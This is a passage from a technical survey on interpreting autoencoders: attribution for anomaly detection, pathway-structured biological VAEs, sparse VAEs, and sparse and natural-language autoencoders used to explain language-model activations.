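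Vasili and colleagues used the expected course of a shutdown, updated second by second, as the reference for each signal. Such software usually uses the signal's overall average, which would be misleading here because reactor power falls steeply during a shutdown, and a sudden return to the average would itself be abnormal. The method correctly identified 95% to 99% of the falsified stretch of every signal in all six scenarios.

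This result depends heavily on the reference. Operators know when someone has pressed the shutdown button and how each signal should then behave. The unaltered signals followed the expected course, so simply subtracting that course from the readings might also have exposed the falsified signals. Still, the study shows that reconstruction errors can be traced to individual sensors when engineers can supply a trustworthy reference.

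Without a known course of events, one can take reference values from similar periods. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces one sensor's value at one moment with values from similar time windows and averages the change in the anomaly score. Adding up these averages over time gives a score for each sensor. Adding them up over sensors shows when the anomaly began, which can help separate a cause from its later effects.

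*Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) found, in tests with planted faults, that more accurate reconstruction did not ensure better diagnosis. Some models were trained with extra rules, such as that two variables must be equal. With two measurements hidden, one combination of rules left more faults undiagnosed than training without rules. Duplicated faults remained ambiguous. The approach still identified the faulty pump in 29 of 30 recordings from an industrial test system, so ambiguity can be avoided when the other measurements constrain the cause well enough.

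### Anomalies that leave no error

All of these methods need a reconstruction error to explain. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an input can be far from all the training data and still have no reconstruction error. For example, if both thermometers read 1,000 degrees, every network in the first table reconstructs the record perfectly because the two readings agree. Gradients, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a normal reference then give both sensors a score of zero.

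Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder always reconstructs some inputs far from the data, because it reconstructs every point of the subspace that PCA finds, and this subspace extends infinitely. Networks with ReLU units can do the same. Beyond the edge of the data, their units often stop switching on or off, so the network becomes linear there and may continue to reconstruct inputs along some direction. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which reduces this problem, but networks that use them can still give low errors in the gap between two clusters of normal data.

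The researchers also found such blind spots in networks trained on images of handwritten digits. The codes had only two coordinates, so they could decode a grid of codes and measure the network's reconstruction error on each resulting image. In a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, one image that resembled none of them had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a training image was 8.47. In a network trained on 0 and 1, an image that mixed the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

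Bouman and Heskes searched for these images, so their results show that blind spots exist but not how often real faults lie in them. Checking the code as well as the error would catch the two thermometers at 1,000 degrees, since their code would also be 1,000. It might miss the mixture of 0 and 1, whose code lies between the two groups of normal codes.

They recommend searching for blind spots before relying on a network, using a grid for small codes and a gradient-based search for larger ones. The search has to be repeated after any retraining. In their experiments, whether blind spots were easy to find depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

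## Autoencoders built so that feature roles can be read off

Researchers can restrict a network's connections before training, rather than explain the network afterward, so that some of its weights show directly what a feature does. Most of these designs come from biology, where databases already list groups of genes that work together. Each restriction makes only one part of the network readable, and often makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

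### Linear decoders

Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, kept the nonlinear encoder of a VAE for gene activity in single cells, but made the decoder linear. Leaving aside adjustments for count data, the reconstruction of gene $i$ is

$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, z_j.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the effect of coordinate $j$ on gene $i$, and it is the same in every cell. A table of weights therefore gives these effects directly, without the latent traversals that a nonlinear decoder requires.

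Svensson and colleagues trained a version with 20 coordinates on 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. Two of the coordinates together separated three cell types. One coordinate controlled Pou5f1 and Tdgf1, which are important in early development, and the other controlled genes for haemoglobin, which red blood cells need. The reconstruction error was higher than with a nonlinear decoder. *siVAE* (2023) is designed to avoid this extra error by keeping the decoder nonlinear and adding a term to the loss that encourages interpretability. It outperformed the linear-decoder network in that paper's tests.

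The weights describe only the decoder. They show which genes change when a coordinate changes, but not which genes the nonlinear encoder uses to set that coordinate. The axes are not fixed either. If coordinate 1 controls genes A and B in one network, and coordinate 2 controls genes C and D, a second network could instead use the sum and difference of these coordinates, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

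| Gene | Weights in the first network | Weights in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| C and D | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |

Both networks give the same reconstructions and fit the VAE's standard normal prior equally well. Both also have decoder columns at right angles, so a VAE's tendency towards such columns does not favour either one. A biologist would read two separate gene groups from the first network and one group of four genes from the second.

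### Connections that follow known pathways

One way to rule out the second network is to forbid some of its connections. VEGA, which Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021) introduced in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, assigns each code coordinate to a pathway, a set of genes known to take part in the same process. Its decoder is linear with a mask:

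$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, z_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0,$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if gene $i$ belongs to pathway $j$ and 0 otherwise. With the pathways {A, B} and {C, D}, gene A can't depend on coordinate 2, so the rotated weights are impossible. Requiring positive weights also prevents a coordinate from changing sign between runs.

VEGA's encoder has no mask. The coordinate for {A, B} can affect only those two genes, but the encoder may compute it from all four. If the two pathways tend to be active together, C and D carry information about coordinate 1, and a well-trained encoder will use it, especially when the measurements of A and B are noisy. The pathway's name therefore describes what the coordinate predicts, but its value may come partly from other genes. Seninge and colleagues recommend adding up to 16 unnamed coordinates without a mask to capture genes that no pathway covers.

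Other designs move the restriction or loosen it. *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2023) describes expiMap, which lets a coordinate affect genes outside its pathway because pathway lists are incomplete. It penalises the absolute values of the weights on those outside genes, so that only the most useful ones remain. A second penalty switches off whole pathways that add little to the reconstruction.

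pmVAE gives each pathway a small nonlinear autoencoder of its own, called a module, and adds up the modules' outputs. A module can read and affect only its pathway's genes, so the mask covers both halves of the network. However, a module may have several code coordinates, and Janizek and colleagues point out that the architecture does not explain how those coordinates differ.

De la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, mask only the encoder. The first layer of their network, SENA, has one unit for each pathway:

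$$\alpha_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_i M_{ik}\, w_{ik}\, x_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $M_{ik}$ is 1 for genes in pathway $k$ and a chosen number $\lambda$ for all others. The next layer mixes these pathway units freely to produce the code, so a code coordinate is a combination of many pathways.

| Design | Encoder | Decoder | What the architecture guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
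| Linear-decoder VAE | Unrestricted | Linear | One weight per gene and coordinate |
| VEGA | Unrestricted | Linear, masked | A named coordinate affects only its pathway's genes |
| expiMap | Unrestricted | Linear, with a penalty outside the pathway | Every gene that a coordinate affects has a visible weight |
| pmVAE | Masked | Masked | A module reads and affects only its pathway's genes |
| SENA with $\lambda = 0$ | Masked first layer | No pathway mask | A first-layer unit reads only its pathway's genes |

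### What the masks cost

De la Fuente and colleagues used data from leukaemia cells to measure how the mask affected reconstruction. The table gives the mean squared error for unperturbed cells.

| Code coordinates | No mask | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.0215 | 0.0213 | 0.0231 |
| 35 | 0.0250 | 0.0246 | 0.0263 |
| 5 | 0.0279 | 0.0281 | 0.0288 |

The strict mask raised the error by 3% to 7%, while the soft mask barely raised it. But the soft mask does not limit what the encoder can compute, because a weight ten times as large fully compensates for a mask entry of 0.1. It only makes the encoder slower to learn to use genes outside the pathway. In a separate test on simpler autoencoders, de la Fuente and colleagues found that the encoder with $\lambda = 0.1$ was only slightly sparser than an unrestricted one.

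Seninge and colleagues tested VEGA with a mask on the encoder, the decoder and both, and each version performed slightly worse than the model without a mask. They chose the decoder mask because it separated known cell types best. They also acknowledge that the single linear layer limits how well VEGA can generate realistic data.

The loss function can also encode pathways. In *A variational autoencoder trained with priors from canonical pathways*, Liu, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2024) gave each of 50 code coordinates a prior centred, for each sample, on the average expression of one pathway's genes. The factor $\beta$ from the beta-VAE sets how strongly the code must follow this prior.

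| Prior | $\beta$ | Reconstruction loss | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1 | 2,781 | 184.5 |
| Pathway averages | 1 | 2,759 | 160.3 |
| Standard normal | 250 | 5,900 | 7.4 |
| Pathway averages | 250 | 5,740 | 8.1 |

Using pathway averages did not by itself increase the loss, but raising $\beta$ doubled it with either prior. With $\beta = 1$, the coordinates can differ greatly from the averages they are named after. With $\beta = 250$, they stay close to those averages, so the names are more reliable, but the network adds less because the averages can be calculated without one.

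### Codes made of selected inputs

A code is easiest to read when each coordinate is simply one of the input features. Balın, Abid and Zou introduced a network of this kind, the concrete autoencoder, in 2019. Each code coordinate starts as a weighted average of all the inputs,

$$z_j = \sum_i m_{ji}\, x_i, \qquad m_j = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \alpha_j + \text{noise}}{T}\right),$$

where the positive numbers $\alpha_j$ are learned and the softmax turns its inputs into positive weights that sum to 1. As the temperature $T$ falls during training, one weight in each average approaches 1 and the others approach 0. At the end, the encoder just copies $k$ of the input features, and a nonlinear decoder reconstructs the rest from them.

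The encoder's attributions are now trivial, because each coordinate has a gradient of 1 for its own feature and 0 for all others. In practice, a laboratory could also stop measuring the features that the network does not select. The decoder is still a black box, and one has to study it to find out which features each selected input helps to reconstruct.

The drawback is that a selected feature includes its measurement noise. With the two noisy thermometers from earlier, a concrete autoencoder with one coordinate can only copy one reading, which gives twice the mean reconstruction error of averaging both.

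The network also has to select one of the two thermometers, and the data give no reason to prefer either. We can see exactly how the network uses its inputs, but an unselected feature may be just as informative as a selected one. Lists of selected features can differ widely. Kong and colleagues' landmark genes, for example, overlapped little with the existing set.

### Sparse decoders and anchor features

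VEGA needs a list of pathways in advance. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, instead let the network learn which features depend on which coordinates, and prove that under certain conditions the data determine the coordinates. Their model, the sparse VAE, gives each feature $i$ its own vector of selector weights $w_i$:

$$\hat{x}_i = g_i(w_i \odot z),$$

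where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If $w_{ij} = 0$, feature $i$ can't depend on coordinate $j$. A prior on the selector weights pushes most of them towards zero and leaves the others free to be large. The decoder is nonlinear, so a nonzero weight shows that a feature may depend on a coordinate but not the form of that dependence.

The proof relies on anchor features, which depend on only one factor. Moran and colleagues assume that every factor has at least two anchors and that both depend on it through the same function. Nobody has to know in advance which features they are. The result has two parts, both for unlimited data:

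1. If the anchors are known, any two solutions that fit the data equally well have the same coordinates up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each, $z_j = h_j(\tilde{z}_j)$.
2. Under two further assumptions, and some technical conditions, the covariances between features reveal which ones are the anchors.

The first part holds because an anchor is a noisy measurement of a single factor, so a coordinate that mixed two factors would not match it. As an example of the second part, suppose two factors each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. Features A and B each equal factor 1 plus independent noise, C equals factor 2 plus noise, and E equals half of factor 1 plus half of factor 2 plus noise. A's covariance is 1 with B, 0.8 with E and 0.6 with C, and the largest value identifies B as the other anchor for factor 1.

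The further assumptions ensure that this pattern appears. One requires that each factor's variance exceed its covariance with any other factor. Moran and colleagues give the example of news articles in which sport and politics always occur together, which would make the two topics' anchor words indistinguishable. The other requires that an anchor have a larger covariance with the other anchors of the same factor than with any other feature. Whether this holds depends on the units of measurement. If someone recorded E in a unit half as large, its covariance with A would be 1.6 and B would no longer stand out.

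The factors don't need to be independent, unlike in the ICA approach described earlier. The result is also compatible with the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, which allows any generating process, because it assumes a sparse process with anchors.

The two thermometers satisfy the anchor condition for temperature because both record it in the same way. The redundancy that made it impossible to tell from the data which thermometer the encoder uses now helps identify the temperature coordinate. But the theorem covers only the factors and the decoder. The sparse VAE's encoder is ordinary and may still use either thermometer or both.

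In a simulation with seven features and two correlated factors, Moran and colleagues gave the network five coordinates. It correctly switched off three and recovered both factors, while an ordinary VAE recovered only one well. The supposed anchors include pairs such as $4z_2$ and $5z_2$, which are not the same function, so the method can work when the anchor assumption holds only approximately. Recovery got worse when the correlation between factors exceeded 0.4.

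The sparse decoder did not make predictions worse on real data. Its negative log-likelihood on held-out film ratings (lower is better) was 170.9, compared with 175.9 for an ordinary VAE. On word counts from paper abstracts, the figures were 245.0 and 252.6. The film coordinates included one for science fiction and one for animated children's films, although non-negative matrix factorisation, a much older method, also found readable topics.

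Training requires a lot of computation because each step runs the decoder once for every feature. The design also does not suit photographs, because a given pixel has no consistent meaning from one image to the next. The theorem describes the best solutions but does not guarantee that training will find one.

### Whether a named coordinate deserves its name

People name a sparse VAE's coordinates after looking at the weights, whereas a pathway network's units are named before training, which optimizes only the accuracy of the reconstruction or prediction. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* that a unit is not guaranteed to keep its pathway's biological meaning. Training may set most of the pathway's weights near zero and use only a few genes, which may also belong to other pathways. If the relevant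 process is missing from the database, its signal will pass through whichever pathways share its genes. The paper recommends treating the results as suggestions.

One way to check a name is to look at cells where the pathway's state is known. VEGA's coordinate for interferon signalling separated immune cells treated with interferon from untreated ones. In developing brain tissue, its coordinate for cell division had an $R^2$ of 0.64 with the activity of MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells that is not in the pathway's gene list. This is encouraging, but the check is only partly independent if MKI67 was among the inputs, because the unmasked encoder could have used it directly.

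De la Fuente and colleagues tested 37 genes that other researchers had perturbed one at a time. For almost every gene, the pathway units that contained it changed more on average than the others, in two cases by a factor of more than ten. But perturbing a gene changes its expression, which is an input to exactly those units, so a unit with a random set of genes would also respond if the set included the perturbed gene. Hiding that gene from the encoder would make the test more informative. They also found five strong responses in pathways that did not contain the perturbed gene. That gene's direct input to the unit can't explain these responses, which might reflect real biology or an inaccurate name for the unit.

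### Random pathways as a control

A more general test replaces the known pathways with random sets of genes. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 published networks in *Sparsity is All You Need*, keeping the number of connections the same. They ran both versions of each network 20 times with different training and test splits. None of the networks did significantly better with the real pathways, and three (PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG) did significantly better with random ones. The table includes these three and two others. The C-index measures how well a network ranks patients by survival, on the same scale as the area under the ROC curve.

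| Network | Measure | Known pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | Area under ROC curve | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PINNet | Area under ROC curve | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| AutoSurv | C-index | 0.734 | 0.732 |

The differences are small, so the result is better evidence that real pathways don't help than that random ones help. A lucky random choice probably doesn't explain the result, because five of the networks gave similar results with 30 different randomisations.

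The random versions also found many of the same genes. Of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG, 21 had known links to tumours when the network used real pathways, and 20 did when it used random ones. Finding known disease genes is therefore weak evidence that a network's pathway structure is meaningful, since those genes may be informative enough to rank highly in any network.

All 15 networks make predictions, and only one, *Autosurv* (2024), first compresses the data with a VAE. Caranzano and colleagues did not measure reconstruction. Equal accuracy means that a network's accuracy can't be used to justify the names given to its units. The named units could still be meaningful, because a pathway unit could track its process faithfully without improving the prediction.

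Defenders of these designs often cite comparisons with fully connected networks, which can't show whether the biology or the sparse connections helped because they remove both. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), a critical review, describes tests in which PINNet beat fully connected networks and another in which removing the pathway mask worsened predictions of drug response. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) describes a similar advantage in compressing single-cell data. PINNet shows why the distinction matters, since it scored exactly the same with random pathways.

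*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020) gives stronger evidence for building networks from known biology. It compared a network built from known signalling connections in immune cells with versions whose connections had been randomly shuffled. The shuffled networks generally predicted less well, contrary to the later results of Caranzano and colleagues. Before correction, known regulators of the signal stood out about as strongly in the shuffled networks as in the real one. After a correction that used networks trained on control inputs, the real network was among those with the strongest enrichment for known regulators. Biological connections can therefore improve an explanation, but here the improvement appeared only after a correction that many studies omit.

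Pathway databases contain errors, but Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* that networks built from them remove false connections during training. If so, a partly wrong gene list harms predictions less. The unit may still need a new name, because the genes that remain after pruning may no longer represent the pathway in the database.

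### Repeated training and overlapping pathways

Even when a network's units are named in advance, different training runs can use them differently. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) trained the same network repeatedly on the same data and found that the importance of the named units varied with the random starting weights. Some units also scored highly because of their position in the network, for example because many connections passed through them. The study exposed this bias using shuffled labels and artificial inputs whose correct explanation was known.

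Ruiz-Arenas, Marín-Goñi and colleagues (2024), in *NetActivity enhances transcriptional signals by combining gene expression*, measured how well a pathway autoencoder's scores agreed between training runs. They trained it from six sets of starting weights on 9,662 tissue samples and calculated the rank correlation between each pathway's scores in every pair of runs. They defined a pathway's replicability as the lowest of these correlations, ignoring the sign. Pathways that closely resembled others had lower replicability. The researchers removed large pathways, then pathways that shared more than half of their genes with another, and finally those with a replicability below 0.7, which left 1,518 of the original 6,915.

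This is a sensible way to obtain stable scores, but the final filter favors stable pathways, so some of the agreement among those that remain is automatic. Stability also does not show that a unit's name is correct, since a unit with a random set of genes could reach the same weights in every run.

When pathways overlap, the data may not determine which decoder is correct. For example, suppose coordinate 1 belongs to the pathway {A, B} and coordinate 2 to the larger pathway {A, B, C}. The two decoders in the table both respect the mask and can produce the same data.

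| Decoder | Coordinate 1 measures | Code for a cell with A = B = C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equal $z_1 + z_2$, C equals $z_2$ | The activity of A and B beyond that of C | (0, 2) |
| A and B equal $z_1$, C equals $z_2$ | The total activity of A and B | (2, 2) |

The smaller pathway is inactive in this cell according to the first network, but active according to the second. In the second network, the coordinate named after {A, B, C} controls only C. The VAE's prior favours the version whose coordinates are less correlated. Which version that is depends on the dataset's statistics and may have nothing to do with the biology.

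Seninge and colleagues acknowledge that VEGA's selection among overlapping pathways may be arbitrary, so they randomly switch off coordinates during training, which encourages the network to keep the same information in several of them. In expiMap, Lotfollahi and colleagues instead switch off redundant pathways permanently. If two pathways list the same genes, VEGA may therefore report both as active, while expiMap may report only one, with no reason in the data to prefer it. When a pathway is missing from expiMap's results, readers should check whether an active one contains the same genes.

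VEGA's results are fairly stable when the training data change. Seninge and colleagues left the interferon-treated cells of one type out of the training data, then listed the 50 pathways that differed most between treated and untreated cells of that type. On average, 72% of these pathways were also on the list from a network trained on all the data.

### Attribution inside a structured network

A forbidden connection gives a stronger guarantee than a low attribution score. If the mask prevents a VEGA coordinate from affecting a gene, this holds for every possible code and needs no reference value. An attribution of zero may apply only to the chosen inputs and reference. But attribution works on networks trained without such restrictions, and it can measure the strength and direction of an effect, while the mask only determines whether an effect is possible.

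Janizek and colleagues, who developed the PAUSE ranking of code coordinates, argue that the two approaches complement each other. In pmVAE, they use gene attributions to learn how the coordinates within a module differ. They also suggest adding modules without a mask and attributing their coordinates to genes, which may reveal a process missing from the pathway database.

Attribution could also check VEGA's encoder, which the mask does not constrain. Suppose the encoder computes the coordinate for the pathway {A, B} as $0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2C$. For a cell in which all three genes are one unit above their reference values, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so a fifth of the coordinate's change comes from outside the pathway. Reporting this share for each coordinate would show how well the pathway's name also describes the coordinate's inputs. The share may vary between training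 runs because correlated genes can replace one another in the encoder, so it would need to be measured in several runs.

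## Autoencoders that explain language models

Biologists can check a VEGA coordinate against a list of genes because every input feature has a name, but the autoencoders used to study language models are trained on unnamed inputs. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long vector of numbers called an activation. These numbers are the autoencoder's input features. No single number means much, probably because models represent more concepts than an activation has entries, so each entry helps represent many concepts.

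An attribution that gives entry 1,204 of an activation a high score could therefore be accurate but uninformative. Researchers have to trace the influence back to the words that produced the activation and forward to how the model uses it.

The chain rule takes care of the first part. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, apply it to a language model that classifies patients with Alzheimer's disease. Let $h$ be the activation, $a_i$ the coordinates of a sparse autoencoder's code, and $\psi_i$ a score for how much coordinate $i$ matters. The score of $x_k$, one of the numbers that encode the input text, is then

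$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i \,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_k}.$$

The first of the two derivatives comes from the autoencoder and the second from the language model's earlier layers. Like other gradient scores, $\Phi_k$ assigns no importance to a word that keeps a coordinate inactive.

### What switches a latent on and what it adds back

Researchers call the code coordinates of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) its latents. A typical SAE computes

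$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, a + c.$$

Row $j$ of $W_e$ is the encoder direction of latent $j$, and it determines which activations switch the latent on. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is on. The two directions can differ, as in this example with two overlapping concepts.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
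| Decoder direction | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Encoder direction | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) |

The activation (1.2, 1.6) is twice the decoder direction of latent 2 and contains nothing of latent 1. The encoder directions give 0 for latent 1 and 2 for latent 2. If we used the decoder direction of latent 1 as a detector, we would get a false reading of 1.2, because the two decoder directions overlap. The encoder avoids this by subtracting part of the second entry. The second entry therefore affects latent 1, even though latent 1 never adds anything to that entry. When an SAE has more latents than the activation has entries, no set of encoder directions can remove every overlap, and the SAE relies on the ReLU and the constants $b$ to suppress small false readings.

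Neither direction is readable, since both are lists of unnamed numbers. To label a latent, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and have a person or another language model describe what the passages share. They then check the label by testing how well it predicts the latent's activity on other text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can pass this test because it describes something correlated with what the latent responds to. For example, a latent labelled "legal contracts" might really respond to the word "hereby", and researchers would not notice until the word appeared in another kind of text, such as a play.

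Showing the labelling model near misses as well makes this mistake less likely. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) label the latents of an SAE for images. For each latent, they give the labelling model the patches that activate it most, along with similar-looking patches that leave it at zero. The model then marks the latent as evidence of a defect, a distraction such as glare, or uncertain. Even with the same evidence, any two of the three labelling models tested agreed on only 68% to 81% of the labels.

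A label made this way describes when a latent is on, but not how turning it up changes the language model's output. That change depends on the latent's decoder direction and on everything the model computes afterwards.

### Agreement between training runs

Sparsity rules out many of the arbitrary changes of code that a plain autoencoder allows, so one might hope that two SAEs trained on the same activations would find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows their method of comparison:

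1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other, ignoring the sign.
2. Pair the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Do the same for the encoder directions.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings agree on its partner and both similarities exceed 0.7.

Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. But two latents that count as the same can still be up to about 45 degrees apart.

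Agreement between seeds depends heavily on the number of latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched decoder directions across seeds for SAEs of three sizes.

| Latents in the SAE | Latents with a match in the other run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of latents that are matched falls as the SAEs get larger, but the number keeps growing, so the larger SAEs learn more directions that are reproducible along with many that are not. The largest SAE also had 64 latents active at a time, while the others had 32, which may account for some of the difference. Someone who bases an explanation on one latent from the largest SAE has nearly an even chance of having picked one that another run would not have produced.

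The latents that do not reappear in independent runs seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that an independent run would produce a latent similar to each one. Latents with a high probability carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activation and to predict the next token. Those with a low probability had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

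The unstable latents are not simply noise, however. In a synthetic test with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs could recover the same low-dimensional subspace and divide it into different latents. Suppose one SAE covers a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2).$$

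Both sets span the same space, but the highest similarity between directions from different sets is 0.67, so no pair meets a threshold of 0.7. This is a small-scale example of the rotation problem in linear autoencoders. It suggests comparing groups of latents between runs as well as single latents.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Researchers usually find the latents behind a behaviour by running many prompts and observing which latents' activity rises and falls with it. They then intervene on those latents, either by steering, which adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation, or by ablation, which sets the latent to zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether these observations predict the results of the interventions.

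In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The researchers picked the example afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

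They compare discovery scores with an attribution for the intervention itself. Let $F(h)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let $\Delta(h)$ be the change that the intervention makes to the activation. The attribution is the average, over prompts, of

$$\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h).$$

For steering, $\Delta(h)$ is a small multiple of the decoder direction $d_j$, and for ablation it is $-a_j d_j$, summed over the tokens. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

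Observation can fail here for the same reason as with the two thermometers. If two entries of an activation are always equal and the rest of the model reads only the second, a regression on the first gives a slope of 1, although changing the first alone has no effect. Guo and colleagues give this example and prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which it never varies across the prompts, no statistic computed from those prompts can determine even the sign of the effect. This limit doesn't apply to anyone who can compute the model's gradient.

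They tested the attributions on four language models and eleven tasks, including capital cities and simple arithmetic.

| Intervention | How well the attribution predicted its effect |
|---|---|
| Steering by a quarter of the latent's standard deviation | Median ratio of actual to predicted size was 1.00 in every model |
| Steering by the latent's highest observed activity | Correct sign for nearly all latents |
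| Steering by five times that amount | Wrong by more than half for most latents |
| Ablating one latent | Correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases |

A linear regression on the latent's activity predicted the correct sign of an ablation's effect in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than chance, partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression used only the last token of the prompt, where many latents were never active. Attributions were also typically only 3% to 5% as large as the regression coefficients.

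The failure at large steps is expected of a gradient, since five times a latent's highest activity is well outside what the model normally computes. Steering often uses large steps because small ones change the text too little to notice, so the attribution is better for choosing which latents to try than for predicting their effects at full strength. In every model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. They also beat the method from the Turkish example in three of the four models.

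### What the SAE leaves out

The latents describe only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs. De Santis and colleagues measured how much the rest can matter in PatchCore, an image inspection system. PatchCore stores vectors for patches of normal images, compares each patch of a new image with the nearest stored one, and flags the image if the differences are large. They trained an SAE on these differences, then ran PatchCore once with only the SAE's reconstruction and once with only the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve over 40 kinds of object.

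| What the detector received | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|
| The full difference | 0.872 |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 0.837 |
| The part the SAE failed to reconstruct | 0.870 |

The leftover part detected defects almost as well as the full difference, and better than the reconstruction that someone would inspect. So an explanation based on the latents could be correct in every detail and still describe information that the detector barely needs. The two parts' scores can't be read as shares of a total because the parts contain much of the same information.

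This SAE was very small. It had 64 latents, at most four of which were active for any patch, and it was typically trained on data from about 20 images. The cosine similarity between a difference and its reconstruction averaged about 0.51, so the SAE captured only around a quarter of the difference's squared length. A larger SAE might miss much less, but anyone who uses one to explain a decision could run the same test.

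De Santis and colleagues switched off the latents labelled as distractions, amplified those labelled as defects, and added the leftover part back unchanged. This raised the detector's score from 0.872 to 0.886, while editing the same number of randomly chosen latents lowered it to 0.855. The labels therefore contained information about what the latents do, even though the labelling models often disagreed. Guo and colleagues also keep the leftover part when they intervene, so that their results reflect the edit and not the SAE's errors.

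### Text as the code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids labelling by making the code a piece of English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic, and Chalnev developed a very similar one independently. The encoder, called the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. The decoder, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. Training repeats five steps:

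1. Run the original model on ordinary text and record an activation $h$, scaled to length 1.
2. Insert $h$ into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token, and let the verbalizer write a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give $t$ to the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate $\hat{h}$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.
5. Give the verbalizer the reward $-\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, so that descriptions leading to good reconstructions become more likely.

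The last step uses reinforcement learning because a gradient can't pass through the choice of each word in the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a network that always outputs the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These steps don't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. If the verbalizer swapped "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would stay the same. Ordinary code coordinates lack a fixed meaning because of the same symmetry, which there applies to numbers instead of words. Other parts of the training keep the text readable. Before the loop begins, both networks learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This already brings the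 variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. During the loop, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it learned from those summaries. Some early runs that skipped the summaries produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

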